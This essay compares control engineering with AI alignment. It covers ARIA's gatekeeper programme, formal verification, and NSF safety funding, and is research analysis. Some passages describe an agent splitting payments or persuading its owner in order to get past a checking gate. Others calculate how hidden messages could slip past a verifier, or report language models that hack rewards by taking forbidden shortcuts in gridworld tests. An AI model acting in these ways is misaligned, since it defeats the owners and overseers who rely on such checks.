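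| Specification (0–7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties, or logic in which neural networks recognize human concepts | Comprehensive handwritten rules, and finally everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or improvised tests | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A reliable upper bound on the probability of failure, and finally a proof short enough for people to read |

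On these scales, the filter that protected the bag of Skittles had a level 1 world model, because it relied on a trained simulator. Google's robot constitutions are level 2 specifications, because an AI system that nobody can fully inspect interprets the written rules. Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need a verifier of at least level 8, which can quantify after a finite time how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. A system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

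### What ARIA funded and changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on this idea. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical adviser. The original plan centred on a *gatekeeper*, a verified checkpoint between a powerful AI and the world. ARIA wanted to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. It also hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

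ARIA funded 22 theory projects in the same programme, including Vanessa Kosoy's on the learning theory of AI safety, Abate's at Oxford on certifying agents, and Radu Calinescu's at York on verifying systems with random behaviour. Nine teams working on applications followed in April 2025, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports.

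The plan then changed twice. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit, to be chosen by competition, to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the required abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. In 2026 it also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. One team, SAILS, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

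ARIA's reason for the second change matters for any gatekeeper. A gatekeeper protects people from a model only if nobody can reach that model another way. The programme had assumed that developers might not make dangerous models openly available, and ARIA concluded that this had turned out to be wrong. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann co-wrote the 2024 proposal and now directs the programme.

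As of December 2026, ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is still building and testing its open-source toolkit, and the programme ends in 2027.

Software is a sensible place to start because formal verification has its best record there. In a DARPA programme, a verified operating-system core withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But a world model is also easier to build for software, because a program's behaviour follows largely from its code and the rules of its programming language. Success there will therefore provide little evidence that guarantees can extend to agents whose effects depend on how people respond.

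### An agent with an inbox and a bank account

The braking guarantee depended on five assumptions that engineers can test on a known road. Suppose instead that an agent answers e-mail and pays bills for a bakery owner. A message that seems to come from her flour supplier asks her to send future payments to a new bank account.

Some of the dynamics are known. For example, a payment of £200 lowers the balance by £200. But nobody has a formula for what a supplier, a customer or a thief will do after reading an e-mail. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. It may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a guarantee that relies only on that limit is sound. One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that trained in a simulator where three extra springs represented the soft rubber on the bat.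 The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, although it had no certified limit on its error.

A commenter asked how anyone would set such a limit on human psychology. As with the chatbot and the metal bowl, a model that allows for everything a reader might do would block almost every e-mail, and a narrower model depends on a guess about people. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a sufficiently accurate model must be possible, because an AI capable of dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. That may be true, but the verifier needs a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable.

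The paper does show how to include model error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy with a safety proof for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000 and the agent takes 50 actions a day. The bound is 99.5 percent for one day but only 16 percent for a year. Many errors would do no harm, so the true figure could be much higher. Ammann suggests guarantees over short periods, with a new check before each renewal. Shorter periods make verification easier, but 365 daily guarantees of 99.5 percent still multiply to 16 percent unless someone improves the model during the year.

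Measuring the state is hard because the agent can read the supplier's whole message and still not know who wrote it. A digital signature would show which key signed the message, but a thief may have stolen the key. The bakery can work around this by treating every sender as a possible thief and requiring the owner to make a phone call before the first payment to a new account, though this gives the owner more work. Ammann makes the more general point that a model doesn't need complete data about its starting state if it allows for uncertainty.

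The failure set is easy to state for some harms. "Never pay more than £500 a day to accounts that the owner has not approved" is a formal rule that a program can check exactly. Ammann defends such specifications, which list the states a system must avoid in one setting and don't try to capture human values as a whole. But the agent could accept an order for £10,000 of flour by e-mail without touching the payment system. Enforcing a rule against unwanted contracts requires identifying contracts in ordinary language, which takes a neural network, and the guarantee then covers only the network's classification. Filters on language models had the same weakness.

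The car and the agent differ most in the disturbances they face. A road can be only so slippery, but a thief can write anything and try a thousand versions. The only safe bound is "any text at all", so the designer has to assume that some message will persuade the agent to do anything. A gatekeeper still works under this assumption, because it checks each payment and doesn't need to predict what the agent will try to do. The £500 rule holds even if the thief has completely fooled the agent. This also answers part of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which points out that even a small language model has far too many parameters for verification tools. Nobody has to verify the parameters if every output passes through the gatekeeper, but the protection then covers only what the gatekeeper can evaluate.

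A fallback exists for money. Suppose £3,000 of rent is due next week. If the gate refuses any payment that would leave less than £3,000, a standing order can pay the rent whatever the agent does. With $m$ as the balance, this is a safe set much like the car's:

$$h = m - 3000 \ge 0$$

It works as long as nobody else can draw on the account. Ammann describes a more general version, in which the verifier checks only that a cautious backup controller could still recover if it took over within the next couple of steps. No backup controller can undo an e-mail once it is sent. The system could hold each message for an hour, but this helps only if somebody looks at it in that time, and if the reply is urgent, the delay may itself be a failure.

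Engineers rarely need the last assumption, that the system does not reason about its own checks, because a system such as a car cannot reason about its braking filter. A capable agent could read the £500 rule and split a forbidden £2,000 payment over four days, or write the owner a persuasive message asking her to approve the thief's account. It could do this just to complete its task of getting the supplier paid, without having a goal of its own. A proof that covers every possible output also covers an agent that is trying to get around the gate, but only through channels that the world model includes. In this example, the owner is one of those channels.

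To limit hidden messages in an AI's output, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This works for some mathematical problems but hardly for correspondence. If a million wordings of a reply would pass verification, each reply can carry about 20 hidden bits, and 100 replies can carry about 250 characters. Where a unique solution is impossible, Ammann suggests limiting the AI's choice among acceptable outputs, which is less rigorous.

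### How much a narrow guarantee is worth

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that the proposal's advocates underestimate how much a proof leaves out about what can go wrong in the physical world. He gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard program fail, but the proof didn't cover a broken transistor, the parachute or the Martian weather. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 percent, a worthwhile improvement that still wouldn't guarantee a landing.

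Dickson's most striking example is DNA synthesis. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on human bodies for years, while in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A reader called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed synthesizers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Their paper lists such synthesizers among the easy early projects, but later describes an agent that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound. Dickson's objection is strong against the agent but doesn't apply to a synthesizer that only has to rule out a fixed list of pathogens.

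Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine is the one the proof describes, or that a chatbot accessed over the internet is the system its developer verified. Ammann's 2026 thesis treats this as an open research problem, which is a fair concession. Dalrymple and colleagues had presented certificates as something that parties who barely trust each other could rely on.

Hatfield-Dodds develops software-testing tools and likes formal verification, but objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. In a later comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and complained that its advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that it is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is needed. Ammann responds to such criticism by describing the approach as safety engineering that would let people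 use part of what very capable systems can do, and says it was never meant to solve all of alignment.

That reply is reasonable, and the main question is then how large that part is. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work consists of tasks whose solutions people can formally verify. If the share is large, society could get much of the benefit of advanced AI through gates, but if it is small, companies will have a strong incentive to run agents without them. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit, verified software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that users will turn narrow tools into agents by repeatedly asking them what to do next.

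A more sweeping objection fails because it rests on an impossibility result that applies only to procedures that have to classify every possible program correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues used this result, from computability theory, to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never takes an unsafe action. But a gatekeeper can reject whatever it fails to verify, so it needs proofs only for the actions it allows. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, warned that the popular reading of the result would also make the established field of formal verification hopeless.

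### Cheap proofs

Until recently, critics could also object that proofs took too much work. Verifying even simple properties of software took specialists a great deal of effort, which grew quickly with the size of the program. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to change this, and it has. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean in 24 days.

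The agents did more than translate. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a flaw in a published argument for one of the theorems, and their proof takes another route to avoid it. Nine days after the first announcement, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presented a checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

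Nobody needs to read all 43.1 million lines. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code, and people have to trust only the checker and the statement it checked. Dickson had predicted that major AI support for verification would arrive with superintelligence, if at all. That was too pessimistic about proof, but Dickson had expected AI to help with proving and saw modelling and specification as harder. The new results are much less relevant to those problems, because the mathematicians at Axiom knew what they wanted to prove before they started and did not have to model physical conditions, such as a wet road, that change how a system behaves.

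The bakery owner has no theorem to start from. Suppose she specifies that every payment must match an invoice in her inbox. AI agents might now write a payment program and prove, quickly and with little effort, that it always obeys this rule. If a thief then e-mails her an invoice, the program pays it, and the proof is still correct. Easy proofs remove the work of verification but do not correct the misspecified rule. They could even do harm if customers took "formally verified" to mean "safe".

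AI can also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two candidate rules differ. If a model compared "matches an invoice" with "matches an order that she placed", it could easily produce the fake invoice as an example, and the owner would see which rule she meant. Ammann's thesis gives this work more weight than before. Ammann argues that as machines take over the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme also funds tools for finding hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

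### Probabilities instead of proofs

Proofs about the agent's payments won't stop it from sometimes misjudging an e-mail. Elija Perrier argues in *Out of Control* that alignment researchers should therefore borrow from stochastic control, which models random behaviour and aims for safety with high probability. Perrier also argues that alignment results often concern particular models and are hard to generalize, and that few researchers study how protections at different levels affect one another. To organize the levels, Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware through training and output to society.

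A toy model connects two of the layers:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of the model's parameters, $u_t$ is the training update, and $y_t$ is a score for the output, such as its toxicity. The list $c$ converts parameters into a score, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise. One can then use control theory to calculate the updates that keep the score near a target. Suppose training has brought average toxicity to 0.3, the noise in the output has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the limit is 0.5. About 23 outputs in 1,000 would then exceed the limit. To reduce this to one in a million, training would have to lower the average to about 0.025.

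The calculation shows what a useful statistical guarantee would look like and how demanding a strict one can be. It does not show that real language models allow such a guarantee, because their toxicity is not a fixed weighted sum of their parameters. Perrier presents the equations only as the simplest stand-in. The noise also doesn't search for a message that will work, as a thief would. Perrier mentions game-theoretic control for deception and adversaries, but that brings back the problem of deciding what the adversary can do.

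Developers could instead train the agent to be safe and hope that it stays safe on new tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to doubt that it will. They study a learner that copies one of two teachers on some tasks and then has to handle others. One teacher only does the tasks well, while the other also does them safely. In the theoretical part, the system is linear, the task determines which deviations are penalized, and safety means H-infinity control, which performs as well as possible under the worst permitted disturbances.

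For each task, control theory supplies the best controller with and without the safety requirement. Slutzky and colleagues ask how sharply each of these controllers can change when the task changes slightly. The *Lipschitz constant* is the largest ratio of the change in the controller to the change in the task. If it is 2, a change of 0.1 in the task changes the controller by at most 0.2, but if it is 50, the controller can change by as much as 5, so examples from neighbouring tasks are a much poorer guide. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the constant for safe controllers can be larger than the constant for ordinary ones by any factor.

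The theorem compares worst-case sensitivity in a simple class of systems and does not prove that a trained agent will behave unsafely. Extending the result to learning relies on earlier work that connects a high Lipschitz constant with difficult generalization. The experiments make that extension more plausible. Slutzky and colleagues tested a linear system, a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent, based on LLaMA-3.2, that handled customer records. In all three, the learner copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks it copied the safe teacher considerably worse than the other. The experiments measured how far the learner's actions differed from the teacher's, not how often accidents occurred.

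For the bakery, this is a reason to keep some safety rules outside the agent. The £3,000 reserve rule is the same whether the agent is buying flour or booking a holiday, so it doesn't have to generalize. Slutzky and colleagues did not test such gates, and suggest looking for better ways to represent tasks and their safety requirements. A fixed gate also can't resolve cases where the right action depends on the task. If the supplier really has changed banks, the owner wants to pay the new account, but the gate can only hold the payment until she calls.

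## Funders, venues and careers: the NSF programme on learning-enabled systems

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) left the design open, unlike ARIA, which built its programme around the gatekeeper. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme offered money for research that could make systems with learned components safe with high confidence. NSF ran it with the foundation Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, the alignment funder now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, a quarter of the programme's planned $20 million, as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

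### What applicants had to show

NSF published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF planned about nine awards in each round. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. NSF alone chose the winners. Its partners could observe the process and read anonymous reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal.

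Parts of the call read like alignment research. Its list of undesirable behaviours includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it suggests inspecting the internal logic of learned models to find behaviour that tests miss. The requirements were closer to control engineering. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, state the assumptions about the environment under which it held, and propose a way to establish how far the system met that standard. They also had to validate their methods, and larger projects had to include experiments on an actual learning system.

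The braking filter would fit these requirements easily. Safety means not touching the wall, the main assumption is that the brakes can deliver 8 m/s², and tests on a small car can provide the evidence. A team that wanted to study whether a chatbot deceives its users would struggle to state its assumptions, since nobody has defined the operating conditions of a general-purpose model. That team could still have applied, because NSF accepted empirical evidence as well as proofs and allowed work on systems with many later uses, but the team would probably have had to choose a much narrower setting.

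NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out most work on jailbreaks. Such security research is a large part of what machine learning researchers call safety. A 2026 count used a language model to find 2,328 AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, and about a quarter of them were on adversarial robustness or red-teaming. Only US universities and non-profit research organizations could apply, which excluded companies, where many alignment researchers work.

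### What NSF funded

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Sorted by the main subject of NSF's summaries, they were:

| Main subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 5 | Princeton; Illinois and South Carolina; Pennsylvania and Berkeley; Virginia; Nebraska and Augusta |
| Safe RL methods | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
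| Power systems | 1 | Virginia Tech and Berkeley |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin-Madison |

Eight of the 11 therefore belong to robotics, control or safe RL. The two projects on generative AI come closest to alignment. The Harvard researchers promise theoretical assurances that AI systems "will not stray from their intended behavior", in both the near and long term. The UCLA and Illinois project is the only one whose summary mentions human values.

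The longer descriptions show the same pattern. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* proposes tests on small-scale autonomous cars. Among projects not on the first-round list, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025) monitors learning systems for unsafe behaviour, and *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* (Lindemann, 2025) studies groups of agents in settings such as traffic and warehouses.

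Another project, probably from the same programme, deals with hardware and timing failures, which alignment papers rarely mention. In *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, Peng, Shi and Yang point out that a self-driving car with a good model can still be unsafe if its hardware is faulty or its operating system delivers decisions too late. At 20 m/s, a car travels another 10 m if a braking command arrives half a second late.

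Of these 14 projects, 11 come from the engineering side, and only two address alignment, even in a broad sense. The awards don't show who else applied, so alignment researchers may have been rejected or may not have applied.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a meeting of the programme's investigators, confirms the imbalance. Most of the investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, so the organizers also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to the meeting, held at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025. No participant listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or an alignment non-profit as an affiliation.

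The meeting's report recommends that four communities work together: human-AI interaction, machine learning theory, foundation models and formal methods. It doesn't list alignment. The participants grouped definitions of safety by whether they concerned the system's state, an adversary, or the people who deal with the system. The call had mentioned agents that competently pursue an unintended objective two years earlier, but these fit poorly into all three groups. However, one of the four working groups discussed attacks on language models and agents, which the call had excluded, and the report cites Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI.

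The call covered only two rounds, and NSF has since archived the programme. Four-year projects from the second round can run until about 2028.

### The award behind ReGuard

Pandya and colleagues credit NSF award 2246447 for ReGuard, the filter that taught a language-model agent to steer around obstacles. The award probably came from elsewhere in NSF, although ReGuard looks like exactly what the programme was for. Recipients of the programme's money have to credit its two philanthropic partners, and ReGuard's acknowledgements name neither. The first author and one of the two senior authors were at Carnegie Mellon, which is not on the programme's first-round list. NSF also numbers proposals roughly by year, and this award's number starts with 22, while the programme's call came out in 2023.

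The papers NSF lists under the award are about robots and their constraints. In one, a robot suggests a similar, reachable goal when it can't safely do what a person asks. In another, a robot may influence people, as a car does by inching into a junction, but only while it has a safe way out.

The third paper shows that a learner inferring constraints from demonstrations recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not the failure set itself. Suppose the demonstrators' cars can brake at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s they need 25 m to stop, so the drivers never get closer than that to a wall, and the learner forbids anything closer, even though a car 20 m away has not hit anything yet. The learned rule therefore depends on the demonstrators' brakes. On the wet road, where stopping takes 33.3 m, the same rule would allow a car to be 30 m from the wall, where a crash is certain.

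If the award came from outside the programme, ordinary robotics funding helped researchers apply reachability to language-model agents without a joint programme.

### Where researchers publish and how fast

Before ReGuard, Pandya published at engineering conferences. Carnegie Mellon's *Proactive Safe Human-Robot Interaction* lists two of his papers from 2024, one at ICRA, a large robotics conference, and one at the American Control Conference. Jaime Fisac's Safe Robotics Lab at Princeton publishes at both robotics and machine learning conferences. In 2024 it had two papers on game theory at Robotics: Science and Systems, and one at NeurIPS on "aligning" a robot's uncertainty with the ambiguity of its task. An alignment researcher who follows only machine learning conferences would have missed the two game theory papers.

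Much alignment research appears only as preprints, reports or forum posts, not at conferences. Anyone can easily read these, but a control engineer has to know that they exist.

Alignment also offers a much faster route into research than NSF grants do. NSF aims to answer applicants within six months, and the projects then last for years. MATS (2025), a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, had 98 scholars and 57 mentors in the summer of 2025, and every scholar contributed to a poster session on 22 August. A summer is enough to test an idea on an existing language model, but probably not to build a test vehicle and collect enough evidence to support a safety claim.

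The difference is smaller once there are results to share, since roboticists post preprints too. NSF withheld its free copy of *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* until June 2026, but the work already had a public website.

### What counts for a career

Professors in robotics advance through grants, prizes and reviewed papers. Bajcsy's biography in *Towards Open World Robot Safety* lists early-career awards from DARPA and NSF, and honours from robotics groups within the IEEE, a professional association for engineers. The NSF award, which is among the agency's most prestigious for young faculty according to Lindahl (2025), supports five years of Bajcsy's work on robot safety "beyond collision-avoidance". Naira Hovakimyan, a professor of mechanical engineering who leads one of the first-round projects, told Tucker that her award from the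 joint programme was "very prestigious".

None of this rewards a post on the Alignment Forum, so a roboticist without tenure who has an idea about alignment has good reason to turn it into a robotics paper or leave it until later. This is an inference from what universities advertise, and promotion committees may weigh things differently.

Alignment researchers more often work for AI companies and non-profits. In the 2026 conference count, Google DeepMind had authors on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. MATS led 48 papers, more than any other organization, although the counting method was generous to fellowship programmes. A good summer project with a mentor from one of these organizations probably helps a newcomer's career more than an article in a control journal, which takes longer and which few people who hire would read.

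Some researchers move between the two fields within the normal academic system. Yorie Nakahira, who co-wrote Pandya's ICRA paper, has an NSF early-career award with "misalignment" in its title. In *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control*, Nakahira notes that a controller that ignores how people adapt to it can encourage aggressive or exploitative behaviour. For example, if an automated car always brakes when someone cuts in, other drivers may learn to cut in.

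### Who pays

Open Philanthropy dominates philanthropic funding of alignment research. In the conference count, 120 safety papers credit it, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, the next philanthropic funder, and eight for the Future of Life Institute. No other private funder would influence the field as much by deciding that work on control theory is relevant.

The 120 papers are only about 5 percent of the total. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organization or funder tracked in the count. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. Most of the growth comes from researchers outside the established alignment organizations. Many of them presumably answer to ordinary university departments and government funders, so a change at one philanthropic funder would not alter their incentives much.

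Coefficient Giving has kept some connection with robotics by helping to fund *Beyond alignment* alongside DARPA and NSF. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, supports research on safety tests that both roboticists and alignment researchers need. Schmidt Sciences' *Andrea Bajcsy* describes a grant to Bajcsy and a colleague for a new way to evaluate safety. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the programme behind the grant seeks tests that still work when conditions change, when a system acts over a long period, or when it uses tools.

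The US government may also try again with AI Forge, a planned forum that DARPA, NSF and a federal AI standards centre would govern together, according to Granted AI, a website about grants. Each year it would make several awards of $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to one year. Projects this short would be much closer to the pace of alignment research than NSF's four-year projects, but would leave little time for hardware experiments.

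### Meetings meant to join the fields

Workshops are a cheaper way to bring people together. In 2019 Viktoriya Krakovna and others organized one at ICLR, partly to connect researchers working on near-term safety with those working on long-term safety. They divided the programme into specification, robustness and assurance. About 100 people came, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on the off-switch game, gave one of the invited talks. Krakovna (2019) explains in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, which skewed the programme. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were on that subject, five were on long-term safety and three were on safe RL.

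Two of the five long-term papers could also have counted as safe RL. Vanessa Kosoy presented an algorithm that avoids irreversible traps by leaving some decisions to an adviser. Another team trained a classifier to block catastrophic actions in grid worlds, a simple form of safety filter. The workshop labelled papers more by the researchers' motives than by their methods. One of its panels warned that a solution to a near-term problem may not be general enough for a similar long-term one.

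When Ward wrote the 2020 essay for the University of York, he had worked on York's assurance programme and was about to start a doctorate at Imperial College London on how AI can learn human values. He pointed alignment researchers to York's guidance on hazard analysis for robots that work with people and to DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. He hoped engineers would in return learn about the challenges of more general AI. The essay provided a reading list and a clear description of the separation, but it did not lead to a joint project.

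NSF's approach started from engineering. CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* describes a meeting, held the year before the call, that covered safety and trust in AI mainly through formal methods and theory. This may help explain why the later requirements suited researchers who already worked in those areas.

General AI conferences don't necessarily bring the fields together. The 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) was under way in Philadelphia on the day NSF's investigators met elsewhere in the city. Chaudhri, Deshwal and colleagues list 49 workshops at the AAAI conference, including one that grouped alignment with morality and law.

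The conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a newer meeting place for the two fields. Pandya and colleagues presented ReGuard at its second edition in 2026. Their paper cites both Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence and surveys of safety filters from control journals.

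## Whether the separation is costly or a sensible division of labor

In each of these cases, someone had to state what the system should do or avoid. The table shows how much of a guarantee that statement supported, and what happened when researchers in one field used an idea from another.

| Case | Who states the specification | What is guaranteed | What crossed between the fields | What was lost |
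|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Researchers, by hand | Nothing firm; training pushes the average cost towards a limit | Constrained RL, promoted by a laboratory with alignment researchers | Harms that nobody listed |
| Off-switch game | A person, whose wishes the robot infers | Deferring never does worse, if the person never errs and the robot's model is right | Reward inference, from robots that learn from people | Protection when the model is wrong |
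| Braking filter | An engineer | The car never touches the wall, within its operating conditions | Its mathematics, later applied to text | Nothing in the original setting |
| Cooling plant | Plant managers and Luo's team | 59 rules on settings, but not 24 limits on measurements | No alignment method | Possibly some time |
| Safe RLHF | Crowdworkers, through labels | Nothing firm; training pushes an estimated average towards a limit | Constrained RL | A cost with a physical meaning |
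| Filters on language models | A classifier or a simulator | At best, a learned score stays within bounds | Barrier functions and reachability | The close link between the score and the harm |
| Robots with foundation models | Engineers, written rules and language models | At best, movements stay within stated limits | Constrained training, written rules and jailbreak tests | Most questions about goals and correction |
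| Guaranteed Safe AI | People, as formal rules | Approved outputs obey the rules, if the world model is right | Formal verification | Effects outside the world model |
| NSF programme | Applicants, in plain English | Nothing in general; each project sets its own standard | Money from an alignment funder | Most alignment topics |

None of the guarantees covers a mistake in the specification. This is true for both the car and the chatbot, but the mistake is much easier to find with the car, because anyone can see that it has hit a wall.

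Mathematical methods moved easily between the fields because a Lagrange multiplier or a barrier function works on any number, whether it measures distance or offensiveness. The measuring instruments did not transfer, since a sensor that measures distance can't measure how offensive a text is. As a result, a theorem that protects a car well gives poor protection to someone reading a language model's output.

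The separation does harm if researchers repeat work the other field has already done, or if a system fails in a way the other field knew how to prevent. The cooling plant seems to be only a partial example. The team discovered for itself that managers can't list all their rules. It would mostly have learned from an alignment paper to expect this, and someone would still have had to sit down with the managers to find the missing rules.

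### Agent failures as reinforcement learning problems

*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a 2026 position paper, makes the most direct case for closer ties between the two fields. Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, lists it among Tabitha Edith Lee's publications. It appeared at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, probably Agents in the Wild.

An AI agent fits the standard formulation of reinforcement learning because it pursues a long-term objective, receives observations and feedback, and takes actions whose consequences may come much later. The paper concludes from this that the failures of deployed agents are "structural instances" of problems that reinforcement learning researchers formalized decades ago, and that safe RL offers tools to diagnose and address them. Reinforcement learning researchers would in return get real problems that might expose gaps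 in their benchmarks and theory.

The paper claims that the problems are old and that the old tools help. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) partly test both claims in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted the nine environments of *AI Safety Gridworlds* to text and had language models play them. The models saw the grid and the available moves but no description of the goal or the dangers. In one environment, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square, and the agent loses visible reward for using it only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score always counts it as a violation. All four models preferred the shortcut, whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score.

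Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Visible reward rose, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes got worse. The models were competent enough at the start to find behavior that raised the visible reward, and they settled into it before they discovered the safe alternative. Neither prompts to explore, finer feedback on individual steps, nor a bonus for varied actions solved this.

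The results support, with some reservations, the claim that the problems are old. One environment rewards a boat for crossing arrows on a circuit, while the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini shuttled between two squares and earned a visible reward of 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and earned 24.07. Shuttling was therefore a bad strategy even for maximizing the visible reward, and a more competent model avoided it without any safety method, as Hubinger expected of "accidents". Another Qwen model's hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps, so it had failed partly because it didn't know the task.

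The results are less encouraging about the old tools, but the remedies that failed were general learning techniques, not constraints or safety filters. When Gallego added a separate danger signal to an agent in one of these gridworlds, the gap between visible reward and hidden performance closed. This is the best small demonstration that a safe RL idea can fix a problem from the alignment literature, provided that someone can tell which steps are dangerous. Gallego also cites work from both fields, including a 1999 book on constrained decision problems, García and Fernández's survey, *Concrete Problems* and inverse reward design.

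Better contact between the two fields probably wouldn't have changed Safe RLHF's decision to limit the average. The Safety Gym team had already listed stricter kinds of limit, and Dai and colleagues considered a stricter limit before they chose the average. Members of the Peking group also build safe RL benchmarks themselves, so the choice didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

The oscillating multiplier is a better example of missing knowledge. Control engineers knew why such a rule overshoots and how to damp it long before Safety Gym's algorithms used one. The gap did little harm, however, because Stooke and colleagues published a remedy within about a year of the benchmark. It was also a gap between safe RL and control theory, and had little to do with alignment.

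### Safety as a property of the whole system

Systems safety engineers have a different complaint. They think AI researchers study the wrong object. Dobbe (2025) makes this case in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report, which is a review by 96 experts. Dobbe argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, users and organization, so nobody can build it into a model alone. A reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system. Dobbe calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron because hazards are harder to foresee the more uses a model has, and protections that developers add afterwards may come too late.

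Suppose the bakery owner's agent asks her to approve every new payee, but her phone shows only the first line of each request. She approves a payment based on that line, and the money goes to a thief. The agent and the phone both worked as intended, so a test of the agent alone would find nothing wrong.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 widely used repositories of agent software, examined 385 faults closely, and found that failures rarely stayed within one component. This is good evidence against testing each part in isolation. However, developers had already found these faults, so the study doesn't show that a hazard analysis would have found them earlier. A software fault also differs from an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal.

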